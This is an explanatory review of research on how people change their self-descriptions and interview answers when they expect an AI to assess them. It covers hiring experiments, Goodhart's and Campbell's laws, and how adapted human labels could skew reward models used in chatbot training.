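# How people change their answers when an AI reads them, and what that means for human feedback used in training

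## What changes when people know their words will be scored

Employers, schools, survey firms and AI developers use AI readers, which are programs or models that score, screen or analyse what people write and say. People are under AI scrutiny when they know or believe that an AI reader will judge their answer. They often give an adapted answer, one that differs from what they would have written otherwise. Researchers have looked for adapted answers in hiring, essay marking, paid writing, surveys and bargaining games. AI developers have a further reason to care, because they train their models partly on human judgements, which people may adapt too.

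*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports that people describe themselves as more analytical when they expect an AI to assess them. Participants rated themselves from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I would figure things out logically". In three separate groups, people who expected no assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor 5.60, and those who expected an AI 5.85. Many participants answered under two of the three conditions, at least four days apart. Those who answered first with no assessment and then for an AI went from 5.39 to 5.87. Those who answered for both a human and an AI, in either order, averaged 5.52 for the human and 6.00 for the AI. In both comparisons, the same people rated themselves about half a point higher for the AI. This is one instance of what the paper calls the AI assessment effect. It is a change in how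 people described themselves, and the researchers did not watch them work.

### Reactivity and the Hawthorne studies

Reactivity occurs when measuring something changes it. The classic example comes from Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, a telephone equipment factory outside Chicago, where engineers began varying the lighting in 1924 to see whether better light made workers more productive. According to later textbooks, output rose with every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lamps, because the workers were responding to the attention. Researchers have called this the Hawthorne effect since the 1950s.

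The original Hawthorne result has mostly not held up. Levitt and List (2009) tracked down the lighting records, which most scholars believed lost, and analyzed them in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* The engineers had made all their lighting changes on Mondays, and output jumped on those days, but it jumped in the same way on Mondays when nobody changed the lights. Output was also 3 to 4 percent higher while experiments were under way, but that difference disappeared once Levitt and List accounted for month-to-month changes in each room's output.

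Later studies make a better case that taking part in research changes behaviour, though by no fixed amount. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covered 19 studies designed to look for the effect, nearly all in the health sciences. Twelve found statistically significant evidence of some effect. Where results could be pooled, the odds of the behaviour being studied were about 17 percent higher among people whom researchers had observed or questioned, but the studies differed so much that the reviewers doubted there was a single effect. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) found 41 percent higher odds across 15 studies. In the eight better-designed studies, the odds were only 4 percent higher, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. It is therefore a poor starting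 assumption that people behave differently when watched, and a claim about AI scrutiny needs its own evidence and its own comparison group.

### Looking good, and to whom

In the usual explanation of the Hawthorne effect, as McCambridge and colleagues describe it, people who know they are being observed form beliefs about what the researchers expect and then act more in line with those expectations. They do this partly because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good to the listener, as when an applicant plays down a drinking habit. Impression management is broader and covers any effort to control how one appears to others, including choosing what to stress for a particular audience. An applicant who sounds bold for one employer and careful for another is managing impressions, even if neither trait is more respectable than the other.

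Reactivity can also occur without any wish to impress, because a question can make people think about something they had not considered. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* cites an old finding that interviewing people about whether they intend to vote changes how likely they are to vote. Across the systematic reviews it summarises, such effects are real but typically small.

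Strategic responding is narrower. It means changing an answer on purpose, to get a better score or to influence what others do with it. Drawing on earlier research into accountability, Goergen and colleagues say it is most likely when people know, or think they know, both what the assessor is assessing and which answer the assessor will favour. An applicant who believes that a program counts pauses, but has no idea whether pauses raise or lower the score, would not know whether to pause more or less.

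Neither belief has to be true to change how people answer. When an organisation explains nothing, people rely on lay beliefs, their everyday assumptions about how AI works and what it rewards. Goergen and colleagues withheld all details of the task in one experiment, and participants still described themselves differently for an AI than for a human. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) lists secrecy as one way to limit manipulation, since applicants who do not know which measures count will distort them less. But secrecy about an AI reader may only leave people to act on their guesses.

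### Constructs, proxies and two laws

A construct is the quality someone wants to measure, such as competence, writing ability or trust. Nobody can observe these directly, so the measurer counts something else, called a proxy. AI has made proxies much easier to produce. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI measurement in economics, note that a researcher can have a model draft many definitions of one concept, with slightly different boundaries, and then apply the chosen definition to millions of texts. It is still hard to show that the definition captures the construct. A standard test, which psychologists worked out in the 1950s, checks how the measure relates to other variables. A measure of trust should rise and fall with the things that theory links to trust, and it should not merely reproduce income.

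A test like that applies only to the kind of text it was run on. Dell and Rambachan give the example of sorting newspaper articles by whether they discuss uncertainty about economic policy. Journalists have no reason to write for the classifier, but job applicants do. A proxy that tracked competence in letters written for people may track it less well once applicants know what the program counts.

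Two well-known laws describe this deterioration. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 work on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when someone uses it for control. The most quoted version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, this happens because people change their behaviour once someone uses the measure, which invalidates it. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will try to influence the number, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

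According to Manheim, Goodhart noticed that inferences about a system fail when its rules change, while Campbell noticed that participants exploit the metric. Campbell's version fits AI scrutiny more closely. One of his cases was a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors were paid according to their pupils' gains on a test and taught them the answers to specific items. The scores went up, but they were no longer a good measure of what the children had learned.

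Neither law holds in every case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) points to formal work in which pressure on a proxy ruins it in some cases but not others. The outcome depends on how often the proxy has large errors compared with how often the goal itself takes extreme values.

### From belief to use

These ideas fit into a sequence of four steps, each of which can fail separately: a person holds a belief about the reader, the belief shapes the answer, the answer is scored, and someone uses the score.

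People's beliefs about what an AI reader counts, or whether there is an AI reader at all, can affect their answers even when those beliefs are wrong. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a game-based hiring assessment from a company that did not mention whether a human or an algorithm was assessing them. The applicants leaned towards thinking it was an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected this, the more they reported having adjusted their behaviour, though the correlation was weak (0.12).

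People who know their words will be scored can change their answers without changing themselves. Most of the harm comes from this, but some adapted answers are better. For example, a student who proofreads after hearing that spelling counts has improved the essay. Adapting becomes a problem when it changes the wording without improving the quality. The problem is worse when people make different guesses about what the software rewards, because differences between two applicants may then reflect those guesses more than their abilities.

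A score can fail to measure what it is meant to measure even when everyone answers candidly. When people adapt their answers to the scoring program, there is a second problem, because the program was fitted to answers written before people knew about it.

Even an accurate score can do harm, depending on how it is used. A shift of a few tenths of a point hardly matters for a rough average, but it can decide the outcome for an applicant near a cut-off. How a score is used also affects what people believe about it. Campbell noted that people distrusted Chicago's voting returns, on which jobs, money and power depended, but widely trusted its census figures, which until then had been little used in politics. He also expected that once respondents knew what an opinion survey was for, local organisations would campaign over how to answer it.

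### Three effects that are easy to confuse

If an applicant's answer changes after an employer introduces an AI screening tool, the cause could be the measurement itself, having a machine rather than a person as the reader, or a scoring rule based on a poor proxy. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison, and a study designed to test one provides little evidence about the others.

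Researchers isolate the effect of measurement by comparing people who are measured with people who are not. In trials of questionnaires, they give the questions to only one of two groups and then observe how both behave. The experiment by Goergen and colleagues allows a similar comparison, between people who expected no assessor and people who expected a human one, and the difference was 0.18 points. But the people who expected no assessment were still filling in a researcher's questionnaire, so their average approximates how people describe themselves unobserved. The 0.18 points is the effect of expecting a judgement, beyond that of answering questions.

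To isolate the effect of an AI reader, a study needs a comparison group that does the same task for the same stakes but expects a human reader. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) used this design in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, where online workers did a real task expecting either an AI or a human to evaluate their output. In the self-description experiment, the difference between the AI and human groups was 0.25 points. Without the human group, a researcher would have seen only the 0.43-point difference between no assessment and AI assessment, and might have attributed all of it to the AI, although roughly two fifths of it also appeared with a human assessor.

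To isolate the effect of a poor proxy, a study has to change the scoring rule while keeping the reader a machine. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports a field experiment in Kenya using an app that imitated digital credit products, which turn records of phone use into a credit score. Borrowers have a clear motive to adapt. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that the paper cites, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. The researchers compared standard machine-learning rules with rules that accounted for how hard it is for people to manipulate each behaviour. The manipulation-resistant rules gave up some accuracy on the original data but performed substantially better than the standard ones. Both kinds of rule were algorithms, so the presence of a machine cannot explain the difference.

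A proxy can also go wrong when nobody adapts to it. Manheim gives the example of height, which is correlated with basketball ability, yet among very tall people the tallest are unlikely to be the best players. This happens without anyone changing their height in response to selection. To separate this error from the effect of adaptation, researchers also need to compare people who know about the scoring rule with people who do not, using the same rule to score both groups.

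### When the answers train a model

The same chain exists in chatbot training, although there the score goes to a model's output and not to the person who answers. A developer shows someone two replies a model gave to the same request, and the person marks the better one. This recorded choice is called a preference label. After collecting a large number of labels from many people, the developer fits a second model, the reward model, by adjusting it gradually until it tends to score the reply people chose higher than the one they rejected. The reward model can then score replies that no person has seen. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

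This procedure assumes that a label reflects what the person prefers. It can tolerate a good deal of carelessness, because misclicks and lapses of concentration produce errors in both directions, which largely cancel out over many labels, but errors that lean one way do not. Suppose that many labellers like short replies but mark the longer one because they suspect that a program checks their work and favours length. Their labels will look just like those of people who enjoy long replies, so the reward model will score length highly and the chatbot will become more long-winded in training. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not reveal the mistake. Here the preference is the construct and the label is the proxy, and the developer would need some evidence of what people prefer when they are not thinking about the checking program.

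## Guessing what an AI assessor values

A labeller who picks the longer reply to satisfy a checking program is guessing what the program rewards. The most detailed evidence on such guesses comes from job and college applications. Goergen and colleagues ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants in total, and preregistered each one by recording their predictions in advance.

Earlier research had found that people think of AI as rational and good with data but lacking in emotion and intuition. Goergen and colleagues suspected that people therefore expect an AI assessor to reward analytical traits and neglect intuitive ones. In *Verzerrte Darstellung*, an article for German personnel managers, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) suggest that this expectation comes from everyday experience with keyword filters and rankings, marketing that describes hiring software as "data-driven", and tips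 that applicants pick up in forums. That is plausible, but the experiments tested the effects of the belief rather than its origin.

### From belief to self-description

The first hint came from the survey of applicants who had played hiring games made by the software company Equalture. Those who more strongly suspected an algorithm reported adjusting slightly more. The survey covered how much they had adjusted but not in which direction, so it could not test the prediction about analytical traits. Nervousness could also explain the link, if nervous applicants are quicker both to suspect an algorithm and to adjust.

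The researchers then advertised a real event-planning job twice on the freelancing site Upwork. The descriptions were identical except that one said an AI would assess applicants and the other said a human would. Applicants were asked to describe themselves "to convince" the AI or the recruiter, using a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The 148 people who applied to the AI-assessed position averaged 4.41, and the 130 who applied to the other averaged 4.02. The standardised difference (d), which is the gap divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.25, a small effect by the usual convention. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.49, so the true effect could be close to nothing.

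The pilot was not a proper experiment either, as its designers acknowledge. They alternated batches of invitations between the two positions and could not guarantee random assignment. Only about one in five of the 1,861 freelancers they invited applied. If intuitive people tend to avoid jobs with an AI assessor, the remaining applicants will look more analytical even if nobody has changed an answer. *Choose what suits you* (2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Applicants with stronger non-cognitive skills expected more strongly that an AI interview would neglect what was unique about them, and such expectations were associated with different job-seeking strategies.

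Study 1 removed this problem by assigning people at random. Its 513 participants imagined applying to the fictitious Horizon University, where either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected the AI rated themselves as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 out of 7) and agreed less with intuitive statements such as "I would go by what felt good to me" (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences had a d of about 0.44. The gap was much larger when participants rated how far they thought the assessor valued analytical over intuitive attributes (5.79 for the AI against 4.19 for the person).

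The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the change in self-description this belief explained. Expecting an AI raised the belief by 1.61 points. Among people with the same kind of assessor, each extra point of belief was associated with a 0.18-point increase in how analytical people said they were. The product of these two numbers, calculated from unrounded figures, is 0.30 points, roughly three quarters of the 0.41-point difference in analytical self-description. The same calculation accounts for a little over half of the difference in intuitive self-description.

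This supports the explanation without proving it. The researchers chose who assessed each person, but not what people believed the assessor valued. People who already think of themselves as analytical may assume that any assessor will value analysis, in which case their self-image would produce the belief. Four further experiments, with 1,424 participants, varied the setting, the questions and whether the assessor was called "AI" or "algorithm". All four showed the same effect, with d between 0.22 and 0.72.

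### Who adapts most

Few personal characteristics seem to predict how strongly people adapt. In Study 2, a sample of Americans matched to the population in age, gender and ethnicity first answered questions about their personality, experience of applying for jobs, and knowledge and use of AI. At least four days later, 1,166 of them imagined applying for a job and rated their approach to tasks on a scale from 1 ("my thinking") to 7 ("my feeling"). Those who expected an AI assessor averaged 2.54, and those who expected a human averaged 3.00 (d = 0.30).

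Of more than a dozen characteristics, only age made a statistically significant difference. Younger people adapted more, and the effect was reliable only up to about the age of 62. Even this result is shaky, because its p-value was 0.030 and testing so many characteristics could easily produce one result at that level by chance. It also misses the stricter 1 percent threshold the researchers used to plan the sample size. People with a greater fear of negative evaluation and less agreeable people also seemed to adapt more, but neither pattern was statistically significant.

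Neither knowledge of AI nor using it in daily life made a detectable difference to how much people adapted their answers. One might have expected regular users to understand AI better and so adapt less.

### How far people move from their ordinary answers

Comparing an AI assessor with a human one cannot show which of them changes how people usually describe themselves. Applicants might, for example, play up their intuition for a human and be more candid with an AI. Study 3 is the most important of the twelve because it included people who expected no assessment. Compared with that group's average, AI assessment shifted people's answers 0.43 points toward the analytical end, more than twice as far as human assessment did.

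Of the 1,485 people who took part, 1,138 came back and answered the same questions again, for an AI or a human, so the researchers could check whether answers drift on their own between occasions. Answers changed more when the assessor had changed than when it was the same, and it made no significant difference which assessor came first. The gap between answers given to an AI and to a human was 0.48 points among people who answered for both, compared with 0.25 points between separate groups. Perhaps people who meet both kinds of assessor notice the contrast and respond to it, which most real applicants would have no chance to do.

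Goergen and colleagues treat the answers people gave without being assessed as approximating "the ground truth", but people with nothing at stake may answer carelessly, and people can be wrong about how they think.

Participants who expected an AI assessor also rated themselves lower than those who expected a human on creativity, willingness to take risks, attention to ethical and social considerations, and the effort they would invest. These questions were exploratory, so the results need repeating. The lower effort ratings are the hardest to explain. Applicants might suppose that an AI doesn't value creativity, but it is hard to see why they would expect it to favor people who put in less effort.

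### The 27 percent

In the most quoted result from these experiments, Goergen and colleagues found that if an employer required a score above 6 on the analytical scale, 27 percent of participants would pass with the answers they gave for an AI but not with those they gave for a human. Goergen and colleagues specify in the German article that this is a share of everyone who answered for both assessors, roughly 390 people. *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (Petrova, 2026), a news account, instead reports it as a share of those who passed under AI assessment. That share must be higher than 27 percent, since not everyone passed.

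The figure depends on the cut-off the researchers chose. These participants averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human, so many people would pass a cut-off of 6 with one assessor but not the other. At a cut-off of 3, nearly everyone would pass both times. The researchers report similar patterns at the other cut-offs they tried, but the German article gives the figure as "up to" 27 percent. Some of those people would also have crossed the cut-off with the same assessor, because people's answers to the same five questions vary from one time to the next. A fairer estimate would subtract the people who passed only with the human.

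Many employers hire a set number of applicants, such as the best ten, rather than using a cutoff score. If every applicant rated themselves half a point higher for an AI, the same ten would be hired. The outcome changes when some people adapt more than others, or when an employer compares applicants assessed by AI with applicants assessed by people. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025) warns that AI assessment may make candidates look more alike. A higher average rating is not evidence of that, because the differences between candidates stay the same if all their ratings rise equally.

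### Choosing under real stakes

People can claim to be both analytical and intuitive on a rating scale, so Study 4 used a ranking instead. Its 1,789 participants, all from an online labour pool, ranked eight attributes from most to least descriptive of themselves. Four were analytical and four intuitive, and a separate test had shown that people found the two sets about equally flattering. Participants were told, truthfully, that the ranking would decide who got into an exclusive pool of research participants. The assessor was described as either a "qualified algorithm" or a "qualified person".

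The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes. The sum is 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four, and 18 if analytical and intuitive attributes have the same average rank. The median was 16 for people who expected the algorithm and 18 for people who expected a person. Moving one analytical attribute up past two intuitive ones would be enough to produce that difference.

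Goergen and colleagues used the same task in three more experiments, each with a third group. The table gives the median sums, where a lower sum means a more analytical ranking.

| Experiment | Participants | Algorithm | Person | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4 | 1,789 | 16 | 18 | none |
| Study 5a | 2,321 | 18 | 20 | 20 (algorithm, after doubting their own expectations) |
| Study 5b | 2,370 | 19 | 20 | 21 (algorithm, after arguing that it can consider emotion) |
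| Study 6 | 2,330 | 18 | 20 | 19 (algorithm first, then a person decides) |

People ranked themselves as more analytical for the algorithm than for the person every time, which is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but the effect is small. The correlation (r) ranged from 0.06 in Study 5b to 0.15 in Study 6, so the type of assessor explains at most about 2 percent of the variation between rankings. The University of St.Gallen's press release *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) quotes de Bellis as saying that "our humanity is lost" in the process. One or two attributes changing places in a list of eight is weak evidence for that claim.

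In the last three experiments in the table, people who expected an algorithm to assess them scored at or near the balanced score of 18, while people who expected a person leaned towards intuition. Nobody did the ranking without an assessor, so these results alone could mean that people present themselves evenly to algorithms and exaggerate their intuition for other people. The no-assessment group in Study 3 is evidence against this, but it used a rating scale and had no prize.

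### Changing the belief

If a belief about AI causes the effect, changing the belief should change the answers. In Study 5a, a third group was told to consider the opposite of what they expected the algorithm to be good at, and wrote down reasons their expectations might be wrong. They then ranked their attributes for the algorithm. Their median was 20, the same as for people who expected a human, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

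Study 5b used blunter wording. Participants read that some people think an algorithm cannot process emotions and intuition, "but this is a misjudgment", and wrote down a reason why it might be able to focus on them. They ranked analytical attributes lower than participants who expected a human assessor did, which reversed the effect. Their median was 21, compared with 20 for the human-assessor group.

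These two experiments are the best evidence that beliefs about the assessor drive the answers, because the researchers changed the belief themselves. But when they tested both writing tasks beforehand on separate groups, considering the opposite closed only a little over half of the gap between what people thought an algorithm values and what they thought a human values. Yet in the main experiment it removed the whole gap in how people described themselves, so the exercise may have worked partly in some other way. Someone who has just written about emotion and intuition has those qualities in mind, and may also suspect that the researchers want to see them. Neither experiment included a group that did the same writing before a human assessment, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

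Many people also disliked the writing exercise. In Study 5a, 196 people dropped out of the group that had to do it, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups. In Study 5b, the numbers were 144, 31 and 34. Those who stayed were probably more willing than average to follow instructions, which would make the exercise look more effective than it would be with ordinary applicants.

### When a person makes the final decision

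Some employers tell applicants that an AI will assess them but a human will decide. Study 6 tested this arrangement with a third group of participants, who learned that an algorithm would assess candidates in the first stages and a person would make the final decision. Their median was 19, compared with 18 in the algorithm group and 20 in the human group, and both differences were significant.

That is a sensible response to the rules as participants understood them, because an applicant whom the algorithm rejects never reaches the person and so has reason to please the algorithm first. People may instead aim for something between what they think each assessor wants. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since nobody faced a person first and an algorithm afterwards. Either way, an employer who adds a human at the end should expect the earlier answers to remain somewhat adapted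 to the algorithm.

### Other evidence, and other guesses

The closest thing to an independent replication, *Lay beliefs about AI assessment of interpersonal skills in personnel selection* (Cheong, Huh and Puntoni, 2025), came out within weeks of the original paper. In a series of surveys and experiments, the researchers found that people think AI is worse than humans at assessing interpersonal skills. They did not find the same for analytical skills, so a general dislike of algorithms does not explain the result. Applicants reported putting less emphasis on their interpersonal skills, relative to their analytical ones, when an AI was selecting. Managers were also less likely to give interpersonal tasks to employees whom an AI had selected.

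Goergen and colleagues measured what people believe an AI values, whereas Cheong and colleagues measured what people believe it can assess well. The two can differ, because an employer may want warm staff but use a program that is bad at detecting warmth. Either belief gives an applicant a reason to talk about work with spreadsheets instead of work with colleagues. The correction in Study 5b combined the two, since it told people that an algorithm could process emotions and then asked why it might focus on emotions.

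Both teams looked for a shift between analytical and more human qualities, but other studies have found applicants making different guesses. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) draws on interviews with applicants and on Reddit posts about AI interviews. Nine interviewees and 41 Reddit users described deliberately using certain keywords, and one Reddit user thought an AI interview was less about honesty than about "hitting the right phrases". *From Opacity to Transparency* found that applicants in recruitment interviews may also exaggerate across the board when they have no idea what the program rewards. Someone who thinks the program counts keywords will adapt differently from someone who thinks it rewards logic, and an average score on an analytical scale will miss much of the first person's effort.

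### Whether the belief is accurate, and whether it will last

The belief is out of date as a general statement about what AI can do. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025) reports the result in its title, and describes automatic emotion recognition from video, audio and text as on a par with human accuracy. Cheong and colleagues cite field studies of nurses in which AI may have predicted interpersonal skills better than people did. But the belief may still be correct about a particular hiring tool. In their German article, Goergen and colleagues point out that some tools may favour countable markers, while others use scoring guides that give credit for emotional and intuitive qualities. An applicant who does not know which tool an employer uses cannot tell whether sounding analytical would help.

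The belief may also be fading as more people use chatbots. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 49 percent of American adults have used one, up from 33 percent in 2024. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 which type of AI came to mind first, 29 percent named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. People who think of AI as a chatbot may be less likely to imagine the assessor as cold and calculating.

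Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence for such a change in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and used language models to score the metaphors. For human-likeness, for example, a model estimated how much more naturally "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI" than "it" would. Human-likeness rose by 34 percent and warmth by 41 percent. The review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) cites a study in which most American participants attributed at least some conscious experience to language models, and people more familiar with AI did so more.

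None of this shows that people expect an AI assessor to reward intuition. People can find their own chatbot warm and still assume that an employer's screening program counts keywords. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) also distinguish attributions of experience, such as emotion and consciousness, from attributions of intelligence, so a rise in one need not reduce the other. The most direct evidence on familiarity is still the null result in Study 2, where people who used AI in daily life adapted about as much as everyone else. To learn whether the belief is weakening, researchers would need to repeat the belief questions from Study 1 over several years, asking separately about chatbots and programs that screen applicants.

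## Job interviews asked or scored by AI

The participants in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues rated or ranked themselves on a form. In a job interview, somebody has to ask questions and grade the answers, and an employer can give an AI either task or both.

Studies of "AI interviews" often mix interviews in which an AI asks the questions with those in which an AI scores the answers, although the two affect applicants differently. An AI that asks the questions changes the conversation itself, including which topics come up and when the interview ends. Only the AI that scores the answers is an AI reader, and it changes only who the applicant thinks will judge the conversation.

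Recorded interviews do not quite fit this scheme, because the applicant sees a question on a screen and films an answer without a person or an AI conducting the interview. Most experiments on AI grading use this format, which keeps the questions the same whoever grades the answers.

### When an AI asks and a person grades

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI interviewers with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 67,056 eligible applications between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the remaining 13,396 applicants choose between the two. The recruiters and the voice agent followed the same interview guide and could adapt their follow-up questions. The voice agent said at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human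 recruiter would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the test together.

The firm made offers to 9.73 percent of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70 percent of those assigned to a recruiter. In the AI group, 5.42 percent of applicants started the job and were still in it a month later, compared with 4.62 percent in the recruiter group. Of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, 61 percent had predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. According to the 2026 version of the paper, the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

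In the transcripts, the AI covered 6.8 topics on average and the recruiters 5.5. Applicants had more exchanges with the AI, asked it fewer questions and gave fewer listening signals such as "uh-huh". In recruiter-led interviews, applicants who had more exchanges were more likely to get an offer, while those who asked more questions or gave more listening signals were less likely to. According to Chicago Booth Review, applicants also spoke more directly to the AI and used fewer filler words.

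Much of the difference in applicants' answers may come from how the AI ran the interview, rather than from people giving better answers to a machine. Recruiters cut short about a quarter of their interviews because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace. The AI did so in about 7 percent of its interviews, and applicants who stay on the line longer will cover more topics. Some applicants responded worse to the AI. They were distracted or unresponsive in 12 percent of its interviews, compared with 7 percent of the recruiters', and in another 5 percent they refused to keep talking to an AI.

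The grading also differed, because recruiters graded interviews they had conducted themselves but had never spoken to the applicants interviewed by AI. They gave the AI's interviewees higher scores, mainly by rating fewer people low and more people medium, but then relied less on those scores and more on the language test. The answers may have been better, or recruiters may grade people more harshly after interviewing them. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and it did not measure faking.

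Of the applicants who could choose, 78 percent chose to be interviewed by the AI. These applicants had lower language and analytical scores on average than those who chose a recruiter. Jabarian and Henkel suggest that applicants may see the AI as fairer, more standardised and more convenient. The procedure may also have raised this share, because the voice agent called anyone who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked for a decision. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that all these results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job.

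### When a program grades a recording

Applicants seem to mind recording an interview far more than having an AI grade it. For *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Of the applicants asked only to confirm their interest, 85 percent did. Of those invited to a live interview on Zoom, 68 percent took part, although this group had only 94 people. Of those invited to record an interview, only 40 percent completed it. The researchers told about half of this last group that an AI would grade them and the other half that the hiring team would. Expecting an AI lowered completion by 3 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

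Research on people who complete an interview distinguishes honest from deceptive impression management. Honest tactics include making sure the assessor hears about skills the applicant really has. The most serious deceptive tactic, extensive image creation, is when applicants invent experiences or claim other people's as their own.

Suen and Hung (2025), in *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews*, studied 144 pairs of an applicant and an interviewer or assessor. The interviews were either live or recorded, with or without AI-assisted assessment. The live interviews with AI assistance are a rare test of a person asking the questions while an AI helps grade the answers. They measured deception through applicants' own reports and interviewers' impressions. Recorded interviews produced less deception of every kind than live ones, and AI assistance reduced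 extensive image creation in both formats. Interviewers were poor at spotting deception, except for extensive faking in recorded interviews. Each of the four conditions probably had only about 36 pairs, so these results need repeating.

*From Opacity to Transparency*, which Suen co-wrote with Lakhiwal, Liu and Bala, found that AI grading had the opposite effect. In its first experiment, 466 people recorded answers to two questions for a fictitious management job. On a seven-point scale, those who expected an AI to grade them, with no explanation of how, rated themselves 0.45 points higher on making things up than those who expected a human, and 0.45 points lower on honest self-promotion. Tripling the performance bonus from $4 to $12 made no significant difference to how much people faked for the AI.

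The researchers then repeated the experiment with 398 online workers competing for 100 places on a real two-hour job paying $50. This time they also explained the grading criteria to some of the people who expected a human. Independent evaluators read a writing sample from each applicant, watched the interview and judged how much the applicant had embellished. The table gives the averages, with self-reported faking and interview performance in standard deviations from the overall average.

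| Expected grader | Self-reported faking | Faking seen by evaluators | Interview performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.15 | 2.92 | 0.17 |
| Human, criteria explained | −0.10 | 2.91 | 0.07 |
| AI | 0.30 | 3.55 | −0.23 |
| AI, criteria explained | −0.06 | 3.05 | 0.01 |

The evaluators' judgements match the applicants' own reports, which makes it less likely that people were just more willing to admit faking when the grader was a machine. But few people faked much under any condition. The average self-report was 1.51 on a scale that starts at 1.

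Explaining the criteria removed most of the extra faking, although it might have been expected to help people game the system. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, the explanation mentioned facial expressions, the sentiment of answers, specific keywords and qualities such as teamwork. An applicant who knows that facial expressions count still does not know which ones earn points, so a more detailed explanation could have a different effect.

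Suen and Hung may have found a conflicting result because their program assisted a human assessor, while the AI in the later experiments replaced one. Applicants who expect both a person and a program to check their answers have good reason to tell the truth. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

The design of the interview software also affects how applicants present themselves. In *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces on job candidates'* (2024), Suen and Hung built three interfaces for recorded AI interviews and tested real job applicants under four conditions. Different interfaces could raise or lower both honest and deceptive tactics, so there may be no single effect of "AI" on faking. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the gender of a chatbot's voice affected applicants' language,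 confidence and the ratings they received.

### Why people might fake less, or more

Cheng points out that recorded interviews remove the smiles, nods and follow-up questions that applicants normally respond to. This may reduce faking, because someone embellishing a story can't see whether the listener believes it. That fits the lower deception Suen and Hung found in recorded interviews. But it is an effect of how the questions are asked, so it cannot explain why AI assistance also reduced invention in live interviews, where applicants could still see the interviewer react. Fear that the program would catch a lie better explains that result.

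People may feel less shame about deceiving a machine. In *The Impact of AI Interviews on Candidates' Deceptive Impression Management*, Yang, Zhang and Xie asked 200 people to respond to an interview scenario. Those facing an AI interview felt less guilty about deceiving and were more inclined to do it, especially if they were anxious.

People may also believe that a machine is easier to fool. Agnihotri and Bhattacharya (2025), in *Do job candidates fake to AI?*, found that people intended to fake more with an AI interviewer than with a human one, and that beliefs about how well each detects faking helped explain the difference. The effect depended on how conscientious people were and whether a senior manager had warned them against deception. Both studies measured inclinations or intentions, which may not match what people do when a job is at stake. They compared AI interviews as a whole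 with human ones, so their results cannot separate the effect of who asks the questions from the effect of who scores the answers.

Guilt does not easily explain the results of the experiments in which applicants learned the criteria. An applicant who knows what the program looks for is still talking to a machine and should feel no more ashamed of lying to it, yet faking fell almost to the level found with a human grader. Uncertainty explains the drop better. Participants told the researchers that they had to embellish to do well in an unpredictable environment, and Lakhiwal described them as "throwing the kitchen sink at the situation". The belief that AI is easy to fool could also contribute if learning the criteria made applicants think the program was better at catching lies.

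### Preparing for an AI interview

Some applicants start adapting well before the interview. Goergen and colleagues cite reports of classes that teach people to get past AI hiring filters. The appendix to *From Opacity to Transparency* quotes Fortune magazine as saying that students "are trying to become more mechanical" and that being allowed two or three takes encourages them. These anecdotes don't show how common coaching is or whether it works.

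Recorded interviews also give applicants time to get help. The platform that Avery and colleagues used gives applicants a minute to practise each question before they record an answer of up to two minutes. A chatbot can write an answer in that minute, and the applicant can read it aloud. Live interviews offer less time, but a program that listens to the call could put suggested answers on the applicant's screen. Jabarian and Henkel list reading from a script and parroting buzzwords among the tricks that an AI interviewer has to withstand.

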